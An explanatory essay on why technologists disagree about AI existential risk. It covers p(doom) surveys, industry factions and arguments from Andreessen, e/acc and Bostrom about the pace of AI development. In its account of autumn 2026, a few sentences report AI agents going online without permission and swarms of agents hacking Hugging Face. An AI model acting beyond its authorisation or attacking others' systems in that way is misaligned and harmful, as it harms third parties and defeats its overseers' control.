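# Why technologists are optimistic or pessimistic about AI risk: moral beliefs, psychology and philosophical arguments

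## What technologists disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

People who build, fund or study artificial intelligence (AI) give very different estimates of the danger it poses. A person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is called p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts the chance at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes it is effectively zero. Field (2025) cites both in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* to show how far apart experts are.

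"Technologists" here means academic researchers, engineers, company founders, investors and the heads of AI laboratories. Optimists think an AI catastrophe is unlikely or manageable, while pessimists think it is likely enough that companies should change how they develop AI. These terms describe beliefs about risk rather than temperaments, and many technologists fit both or neither.

### Four questions inside one word

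Optimism about AI can be a view about how powerful AI will become and how soon, how likely a catastrophe is, how large the benefits will be, or what people should do. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Disputes about power mostly concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work, and the route to it called an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading laboratories did. Views on timing have since changed quickly. Mother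 Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as now expecting the explosion in 2027. The most influential new evidence is a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that development at the AI company Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate.

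A person's p(doom) depends partly on when they expect superintelligence. Leaving aside the harm that weaker systems might do, the chance of a catastrophe by some date is the chance that superintelligence arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does, has a p(doom) of 10%. So does someone who is certain that it will arrive by 2050 and gives it a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. News of faster progress should raise the first person's estimate and leave the second person's about the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declines to give a percentage, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*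 reports. He argues instead that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies.

Hopes for AI include medical advances, higher productivity and living standards, and machines that take over dangerous or unwanted work. People can have high hopes for AI and also fear it, since both follow from thinking that the technology will be powerful. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016, found that this mixture is usual. In its 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart add that 59% of the net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. A much smaller poll, which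 the news site Cybernews ran among 103 researchers in October 2026, had similar results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5% expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, while about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly expressed both optimism and pessimism about AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicted that AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten, and in September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* presents Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, as a leading voice of the AI ethics camp. That camp treats extinction as a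 hypothetical that can distract from biased systems, surveillance, exploited workers and the power of technology companies. A scale of p(doom), the probability a person assigns to AI catastrophe, would put the camp near the optimists, though hardly anyone in the field is more critical of the industry.

### How the estimates spread

Two people with extreme views show little about where most researchers stand. The main source on that is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest edition of the survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the method and main results. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and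 kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

The much-quoted question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high figures. Going by Hanania's reading of the published chart in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

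The mean is probably a better guide than the median to how far views moved. Over the year, the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, while the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next. Neither figure describes opinion in autumn 2026, because the answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published.

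In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes a little far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything. But respondents split almost evenly over speed. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. About half gave a disaster at least a 10% chance and only a third wanted to slow down, so quite a few researchers must see at least a one-in-ten danger and still not want slower development.

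A researcher can have a sizeable p(doom) and still worry more about nearer harms, such as deepfakes. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio notes that in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

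### Why two figures rarely measure the same thing

After a public resignation at Anthropic in September 2026, several people with experience inside AI laboratories gave their own figures. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three of them, from Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. Irving states his directly in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The table also includes the AI Impacts median and a result from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected judgements from 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025.

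| Who | Probability | Of what | Within | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | ten years | none stated |
| Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | "we all die" | no period stated | none stated |
| Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | 10% (median) | extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | no period stated | none stated |
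| 272 experts, late 2025 | over 10%, for each of 18 risks | for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | five years | business as usual |

Hubinger and the 272 experts both give a figure of "over 10%", but for different outcomes. The experts' threshold for catastrophe would include Hurricane Katrina, which did roughly $100 billion of damage in 2005 but did not threaten human survival. Williams's 70%, which looks like the most pessimistic figure in the table, applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If he thinks such a world is unlikely, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's.

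Unconditional estimates have the reverse problem, because they already include a guess about policy. As one of Hanania's readers pointed out, some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. Their estimates are low partly because they expect this, so it is a mistake to cite them as a reason to leave AI alone.

The wording of a question can also shift forecasts by decades. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the answers gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions are closely related, and the researchers who ran the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 edition. Katja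 Grace, who leads the survey, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, noting that the organisers put three versions of the question to random subsets of respondents and that each version had a median of 5% or 10%.

Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median of 5% in 2023. People who attend such an event are self-selected, and researchers who answer surveys may be too. Grace's best evidence against this explanation is that 2023 respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people already worried about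 AI cannot account for the result. The sample may still be biased in another way. According to the 2024 edition, researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

These disagreements are hard to settle because forecasters have nothing to calibrate against. They often start from a base rate, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence. They also consult superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of high accuracy on short-term questions, but that record may not carry over to this one. Specialists are no better placed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they have no track record of predicting human-level AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for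 his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Both remarks are probably right, which suggests that a p(doom) should be treated as a rough report of how worried someone is.

### The groups in autumn 2026

The public argument peaked that September. In the previous two months, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) went online without permission. Swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives".

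Accelerationists want fewer restraints on AI. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement prominent since 2023, wants companies to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The "tech right" shares that aim and also argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Texas Public Radio lists among the accelerationists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who together founded a political fund to back pro-AI candidates. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use, has become a leading opponent of a slowdown.

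Those who warn from inside the laboratories include Hubinger, Williams and, until he resigned, Coxon. Coxon complained that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well and race anyway. People at a single company can hold the whole range of opinion. OpenAI's president is Brockman, while Paul Christiano, a member of its board, said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom think in terms of years.

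The best-known pessimists outside the companies are Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares; Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; and Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Much of the money for their kind of research comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. The movement also has ties to the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who founded one of its main funding bodies, now works at Anthropic. Because this community is so small, its members' judgements may be much less independent than their number suggests.

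A fourth group rejects the choice between boosters and doomers. The linguist Emily Bender complains that news coverage treats people in the industry as the experts and everyone else as sceptics. Prospect, which quotes her, argues that boosters and doomers resemble each other more than they admit, since both proclaim that the technology is enormously powerful. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" would leave today's companies ungoverned. Proponents of "AI as a normal technology" likewise reject both the utopian and the dystopian story. Members of this group may well want strict regulation, which is another reason not to infer a person's politics from their p(doom).

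### Three candidate sources of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement may come from unequal information, since laboratory staff see results that companies withhold. But colleagues in the same building also disagree, so unequal information cannot be the whole explanation. Three other sources could each produce differences this large.

Technologists disagree about AI risk partly because their moral beliefs differ. Someone who thinks that advancing technology is a duty and that slowing it is wrong will demand strong evidence of danger before accepting any delay, and may come to think the danger is smaller. Others believe that nothing could outweigh the loss of all future generations, so they will call for caution even at a probability that other people would ignore.

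Psychology is another explanation. People often judge the risks and benefits of a thing by how much they like it, and they reason towards conclusions that suit them. Some accelerationists attribute pessimism to neurosis, and some pessimists attribute optimism to share options, but each side usually applies this kind of explanation only to the other. It is worth applying to both, because an investor profits if AI looks safe and a safety researcher's career depends on AI looking dangerous.

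The remaining possible explanation is that optimists and pessimists are persuaded by different arguments about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own, whether people will be able to correct it, and who has to prove what before anyone builds it. If those arguments explain their different estimates of the risk, two people who came to agree on these questions should end up with similar estimates, whatever their temperaments or investments.

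## The claim that technological progress is a moral duty

People argue in at least four ways that advancing technology is a moral duty. These arguments all rely on a high opinion of technology, but they differ in who has the duty and what it requires.

### A government's duty to fund science

In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the United States' wartime research office, sent President Truman a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. His argument was roughly this:

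1. Health, jobs and national security depend on new scientific knowledge.
2. Companies and universities will not pay for enough of the basic research that produces it.
3. A government is responsible for the health, prosperity and security of its citizens.
4. So the government has a duty to fund basic research and the training of scientists.

Much of Bush's evidence came from the war. He reported that the US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 per thousand in the Second, and argued that the new treatments had depended on years of earlier basic research. In 1950 Congress set up the National Science Foundation, an agency broadly like the one he had proposed.

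The duty Bush described is a government's duty to fund research. A government can fulfil it and still restrict what the research produces, and Bush saw no conflict in doing both. He had overseen the early work on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 he and the chemist James Conant urged the Secretary of War to seek international control of the weapon. He also warned in his report that science alone could not cure social and economic ills.

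### Growth as the source of other goods

Almost eighty years later, Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, gave markets the central role that Bush had given to government. His most general argument starts from economic growth:

1. "Everything good is downstream of growth."
2. Growth comes from population, natural resources or technology. Populations are shrinking and resources have limits, so technology is the only lasting source.
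3. People ought to support whatever the good things in life depend on.
4. So people ought to advance technology.

He does not state the third premise, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about what people ought to do. He does call advancing technology "one of the most virtuous things that we can do". He had been blunter that June, when he called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation" in an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z.

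The first premise is an exaggeration. Peace, honest courts and good schools are among the causes of growth, so they cannot all be results of it. The more modest claim that growth has paid for much of the improvement in health and living standards is hard to deny, and it is enough to justify a general presumption in favour of new technology.

Evidence about a particular technology can still override a general presumption in favour of technology. Growth also requires civilisation to survive. If AI had a serious chance of ending civilisation, then the more good that depends on growth, the stronger the reason for caution would be.

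Andreessen also argues that innovation is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio", citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. But Nordhaus's figure measures how sellers and everyone else divide the gains from innovation. It leaves out damage to third parties, so it cannot show that any given technology does more good than harm.

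Some sympathetic readers accept most of Andreessen's case for growth but reject his conclusions about AI. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84% of the manifesto's 108 or so statements, but he objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* also begins with what the manifesto gets right, then argues that the growing power of technology has made straightforward techno-optimism outdated, much as early economists' theories often fit their own economies but failed in later ones. These readers agree with Andreessen about the past, but they doubt that people can learn much from earlier technologies about one as powerful as AI might become.

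### Deaths that AI could have prevented

In the manifesto's most quoted passage, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented, had it been allowed to exist, are "a form of murder". He was well placed to spread the idea. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had influence with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. Andreessen's firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen discussed it.

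Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. AI will save many lives, for example by finding cures and by preventing car crashes and pandemics.
2. Slowing AI postpones these benefits, so people die who would have lived.
3. Causing deaths by delay is morally like killing.
4. So slowing AI is a form of murder.

The first two premises require an estimate of how many lives are at stake, and Andreessen gives none. About 60 million people die each year. If mature AI could prevent one death in twenty, each year of delay might mean 3 million more deaths. This assumes that delaying AI by a year delays every cure by a year. But new treatments also have to be tested, manufactured and delivered to patients, and some of that would take time however fast AI advanced.

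The argument also holds only if a slowdown would affect the AI that saves lives. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. In the best-known proposal of that year, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Andreessen could answer that he expects AI to be a "universal problem solver", in which case the large general models and the medical ones may turn out to be the same.

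The third premise is more controversial, since many people think that killing is worse than failing to save. But a defender of Andreessen has a good reply. A government that slows AI doesn't just fail to save people but stops others from saving them, like someone who holds back a lifeguard.

If a death from delay counts for as much as a killing, then deaths that AI causes must count as well. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* criticises Andreessen for speaking of murder when regulation prevents a life-saving AI but not when a lack of oversight costs lives. If killing is instead worse than letting die, the deaths that AI causes weigh more heavily than those from delay, and the case for speed gets weaker. The comparison with murder makes the argument sound stronger, but it doesn't favour acceleration on either view.

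Andreessen therefore needs a reason to leave out the deaths that AI might cause. In June 2023 he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being that evolved to fight for survival (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). If he is right, AI won't have an animal's drive to compete, but it could still cause accidents, be used as a weapon, or do damage while pursuing some other goal. He also maintains that AI, like any technology, is under human control. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against assuming this, although nobody died.

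Once both kinds of death count, the argument becomes a comparison of expected gains and losses. Counting only lives, and only people alive today, a slowdown costs more than it saves if

L × D > r × N

Here L is the number of lives that AI would save each year, minus any lives lost to everyday accidents and misuse. D is the length of the delay in years, r is the amount by which the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and N is the number of people the catastrophe would kill. With an invented figure of 3 million lives saved a year and a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.0375 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700. If AI could prevent all 60 million annual deaths, the break-even reduction would be 0.75 percentage points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made much more careful calculations of this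 kind, but this rough version shows which quantities matter.

The formula includes the amount by which a delay would reduce the risk, which is easy to mistake for p(doom) but can be small even when p(doom) is large. Someone with a p(doom) of 30% who thinks a pause would achieve nothing, perhaps because rival companies would carry on, should conclude that the pause would lead to more deaths. But someone with a p(doom) of 2% should support a year's delay if they think safety research in that time would halve the risk.

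The duty that remains is to do whatever saves more lives, and most pessimists would accept that too. It cannot give anyone a reason to think that AI is safe, because anyone applying it must first estimate how dangerous AI is.

### The "will of the universe"

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) derive the duty from physics. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who used to work on quantum computing at Google and wrote under the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on "dissipative adaptation", which is about how matter can organise itself when an outside source keeps feeding it energy. Jezos and bayeslord take this work to mean that matter tends towards forms that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. In their view, life does this well,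 intelligent life does it better, and capitalism, which they regard as a form of intelligence, extends the process to a whole civilisation.

Their argument can be put like this:

1. Physics favours futures with larger and more intelligent civilisations that capture more energy.
2. People ought to help bring about the futures that physics favours, which the founders call following the "will of the universe".
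3. AI and free markets bring those futures closer, and heavy regulation delays them.
4. So people ought to accelerate AI and leave its direction to the market.

The argument depends on its second premise, which moves from what nature tends towards to what people ought to do. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nature also tended towards infant death, and nobody thinks that people should have accepted it. The essay adds that if people have a choice, the universe's tendency cannot be very strong. Someone thrown out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to fall. The first two premises are therefore in tension, because a stronger tendency needs less help from people.

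An accelerationist can fix the argument by adding that intelligence and consciousness are good, so more of them is better. Many people would find that plausible. But the moral conclusion then rests entirely on this added premise, and the physics is only a forecast of how much intelligence and consciousness there will be.

The repair also changes what counts as a catastrophe. Jezos and bayeslord declare no particular allegiance to biological life, and they expect that intelligence will have to move into machines before it can spread to the stars. Someone who shares their values could think machines will probably replace humans and not regard this as a disaster. It would still matter whether the machines were conscious. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligence, arguing that evolution would put it at a disadvantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

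The first premise is also weaker than it looks. The LessWrong essay accepts England's derivation and objects to what accelerationists do with it. The derivation builds on a result that the physicist G. E. Crooks published in 1999. For a process that exchanges heat with its surroundings,

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

where P(forward) is the probability of the process, P(reverse) is the probability that it runs backwards, ΔS is the entropy it produces in the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Billiard balls that have rolled to a stop practically never roll back to where they started, because friction has turned their motion into heat.

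England extended this result to compare how likely a system is to end up in different states. The comparison depends on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the process could reverse, how much energy the system dissipates on average, and how much that dissipation varies between paths. The e/acc doctrine relies on the average amount of energy dissipated, which the other three factors can outweigh.

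The essay illustrates the problem with a tree and its soil, sealed so that only light and heat can pass in or out. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it strikes leaves or bare ground, so the tree adds hardly any dissipation. A rotted tree is closer to equilibrium and, in the long run, more likely. Mercury receives roughly as much total solar energy as Earth but has no life. England's equation also applies only to systems with an outside source of energy. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source, so his theory does not apply to the universe, whose "will" accelerationists want to follow. The essay's author claims less expertise than England's peer reviewers, but these examples are simple enough for readers to check.

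Jezos and bayeslord also doubt that planners can model anything as complicated as an economy, and they argue that societies adapt by trying many things at once. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes in proportion to its variance in fitness. On this argument, regulation that makes everyone do the same thing slows adaptation by reducing variety.

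This is a fair reason to distrust central plans. But selection works by letting some variants fail while others survive, so it offers little protection against a mistake that destroys all of them. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether a society could make such a mistake with AI. If it could, it would need some other safeguard.

### Expecting progress and owing it

The belief that progress is a duty is easily confused with confidence that progress will turn out well. Philosophers have written more about the confidence. John Danaher, in *Techno-optimism: an Analysis, an Evaluation, and a Modest Defence* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He finds strong versions indefensible, but thinks a version based on human agency may be defensible, which holds that people can bring about a good future with technology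 if they work together to do so. Freethink's *How to be a techno-optimist* introduces his paper as an appreciation of how much we need technology, which makes him sound more confident than he is.

Peter Königs, in a reply published the same year, argues that Danaher uses the wrong criterion for techno-optimism. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if they have no opinion on whether good will outweigh bad overall. Königs proposes considering a technology's possible outcomes, along with the probability and value of each. He defines an optimist as someone who thinks this distribution is favourable, meaning that people should prefer the technology's arrival to the status quo.

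One of Königs's examples is a technology with about an 80% chance of a net benefit and a 20% chance of wiping out humanity. Someone who accepted those odds would expect a good result and still count as a pessimist. By that standard, some of the net optimists in AI Impacts' 2023 survey may be pessimists, since many of them gave some weight to extremely bad outcomes. Königs does not say how small the risk of extinction must be before people should welcome superintelligence.

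Neither definition includes a duty to speed technology up. Königs's comes closer, since a person who thinks AI's arrival is preferable to the status quo has some reason to help it along. But a reason to welcome AI is much weaker than an obligation to hurry it, and waiting for a safer version may be better than having it now or never. A person can also feel the duty without being confident that things will go well. Danaher's modest optimist thinks the future could go either way, and that this is why effort matters.

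Andreessen mixes a forecast with a claim about duty. He predicts that technology and markets will work as an engine that "spirals continuously upward". Near the end of his essay, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and everyone is responsible for what it holds. But if the future is open, the upward spiral could stop. A duty to fight for a better world would also cover preventing disasters as much as building machines, so a safety researcher could quote Deutsch just as fairly.

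### What AI executives write

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) offers some evidence of how common such beliefs are among the people who run AI companies. The doctrine is an excessive and often uncritical trust in technology as the superior way to solve complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors who have power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI, and selected 14 texts from 32 eligible articles, blog posts and book chapters. The selected texts were published between 2017 and 2025, two each by Sam Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja.

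Pérez-Urbina coded the texts for twelve beliefs, such as that technology is the main driver of progress or that it will bring a near-utopian future, and for ten ways of responding to concerns about AI. Each text's score is the weighted frequency, per thousand words, of passages that support the doctrine minus that of passages that contradict it. Scores ranged from about −23 to 55, with an average of 13.37 and a standard deviation of 22.49, so the seven people differed widely in their support for the doctrine. Amodei's 2023 text on safety policy was the most strongly opposed to it. Andreessen's manifesto was the only text in which the author never acknowledged a risk unprompted, which fits the omission in his argument about preventable deaths.

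Pérez-Urbina found that such rhetoric increased after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai's score rose from −6.35 in 2020 to 28.83 in 2025, and Khosla's from −0.94 in 2017 to 32.38 in 2024. Pérez-Urbina attributes the increase to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition, rivalry with China, and a reaction against the talk of safety that dominated in early 2023.

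The evidence for a change over time is weak. Only four of the 14 texts date from 2022 or earlier, and only Khosla and Pichai have one text from before ChatGPT's launch and one from after. Pichai's earlier text was about regulation and his later one about innovation, so some of the difference between them may come from the subject. Altman's score rose from 9.51 to 55.15 between two texts he published in the same year. Pérez-Urbina recognises that such differences can reflect the audience and the occasion more than a change of mind.

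The scoring also reflects a critical view of the industry. Rebutting a concern about AI counts towards the doctrine whether or not the rebuttal is sound. Proposing a technical solution counts double, so an engineer who wrote about technical ways to make AI safe could score as a believer. Pérez-Urbina acknowledges that the weights are subjective, likens the doctrine to a contagion and openly wants people to challenge it. A high score therefore identifies a style of writing about technology but does not show whether the optimism is justified.

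None of the study's codes covers the claim that progress is morally required. The two most common beliefs, that technology drives progress and that it will bring a much better future, appear together in 10 of the 14 texts, but both are expectations rather than moral claims. The study leaves the executives' moral motives to later research, and it covers only what they chose to publish. Andreessen says outright that technological progress is a duty, but it is still unknown how many of his peers agree.

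## Why belief in progress can lead to either speed or caution

Many of the people who most fear AI also expect the most benefit from it. As a young man, Yudkowsky set out to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He and Soares now want an open-ended worldwide treaty against it. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that they still seem to want humanity to build it eventually, after a very long delay. So a high opinion of technology cannot by itself explain why some technologists want to hurry and others want to wait.

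Bostrom has argued for both caution and speed. In a 2003 paper he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, but in a 2026 paper he found that launching superintelligence fairly soon is often the better gamble. He considers advanced technology enormously valuable in both papers. The main difference is that in 2003 he counted the lives of people who could exist in the future, while in 2026 he focused on people who are already alive.

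### Counting everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view, on which the good lives of possible future people count in full. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If advanced technology let 10^10 people live around each star, for about a century each, every second of delay in settling it would mean 100 trillion fewer lives, to the nearest power of ten. The loss would be far greater if computers could run human minds.

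So far this is a better argument for acceleration than anything in Andreessen's manifesto. But a delay loses only a short stretch of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Suppose, to simplify, that civilisation could flourish for T years, each as good as the next. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the total value. If the delay also lowers the probability of extinction by r, it gains a fraction r. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

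r > D / T

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, about the figure Bostrom gave. A delay of a century would be justified if it lowered the risk by just one in ten million. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else, including speed.

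This does not always mean going slowly with AI, because r covers extinction from every cause. Waiting would be a mistake if it cut the risk from AI by one percentage point but added two points of risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Someone who expects superintelligence to protect humanity from those dangers can accept all of Bostrom's premises and still want to hurry.

The argument also gives tiny probabilities enormous weight. In a later version, Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million human lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally. Häggström does not favor acceleration either, as his reply to Bostrom's newer paper makes clear.

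### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play is safe.

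In his simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes people have 40 more years to live on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year, and if that risk stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

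If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives an average of (1 − p) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

So launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below about 97%.

This result depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the threshold would be 67%. Anyone who doubts that AI can stop ageing should therefore accept much less risk. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative because AI could also prevent accidents and infections, but a longer life could raise the 97% threshold by at most three percentage points.

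### How long to wait

Few people propose never building superintelligence. The more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. Let m₀ be the annual death rate today (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, an initial risk of p₀ falls to p₀e^(−kt) after t years, where k = −ln(1 − g). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time t, are

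E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

If research removes 10% of the risk each year, p*, the risk at which launching becomes the best choice, is about 19%. Someone who starts with a risk of 50% should then wait 9.4 years. If research removes half the risk each year, p* drops to about 3%, but the wait is only 3.9 years because the risk falls so quickly. If research removes only 1% a year, p* is 69%. The starting risk of 50% is already below that, so the best choice is to launch at once.

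In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption by adding discounting, which makes each year worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, and diminishing returns, which make an extra decade worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Diminishing returns are consistent with the fact that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The delays below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and apply when research removes 10% of the risk each year.

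| What the model includes | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% annual discounting | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

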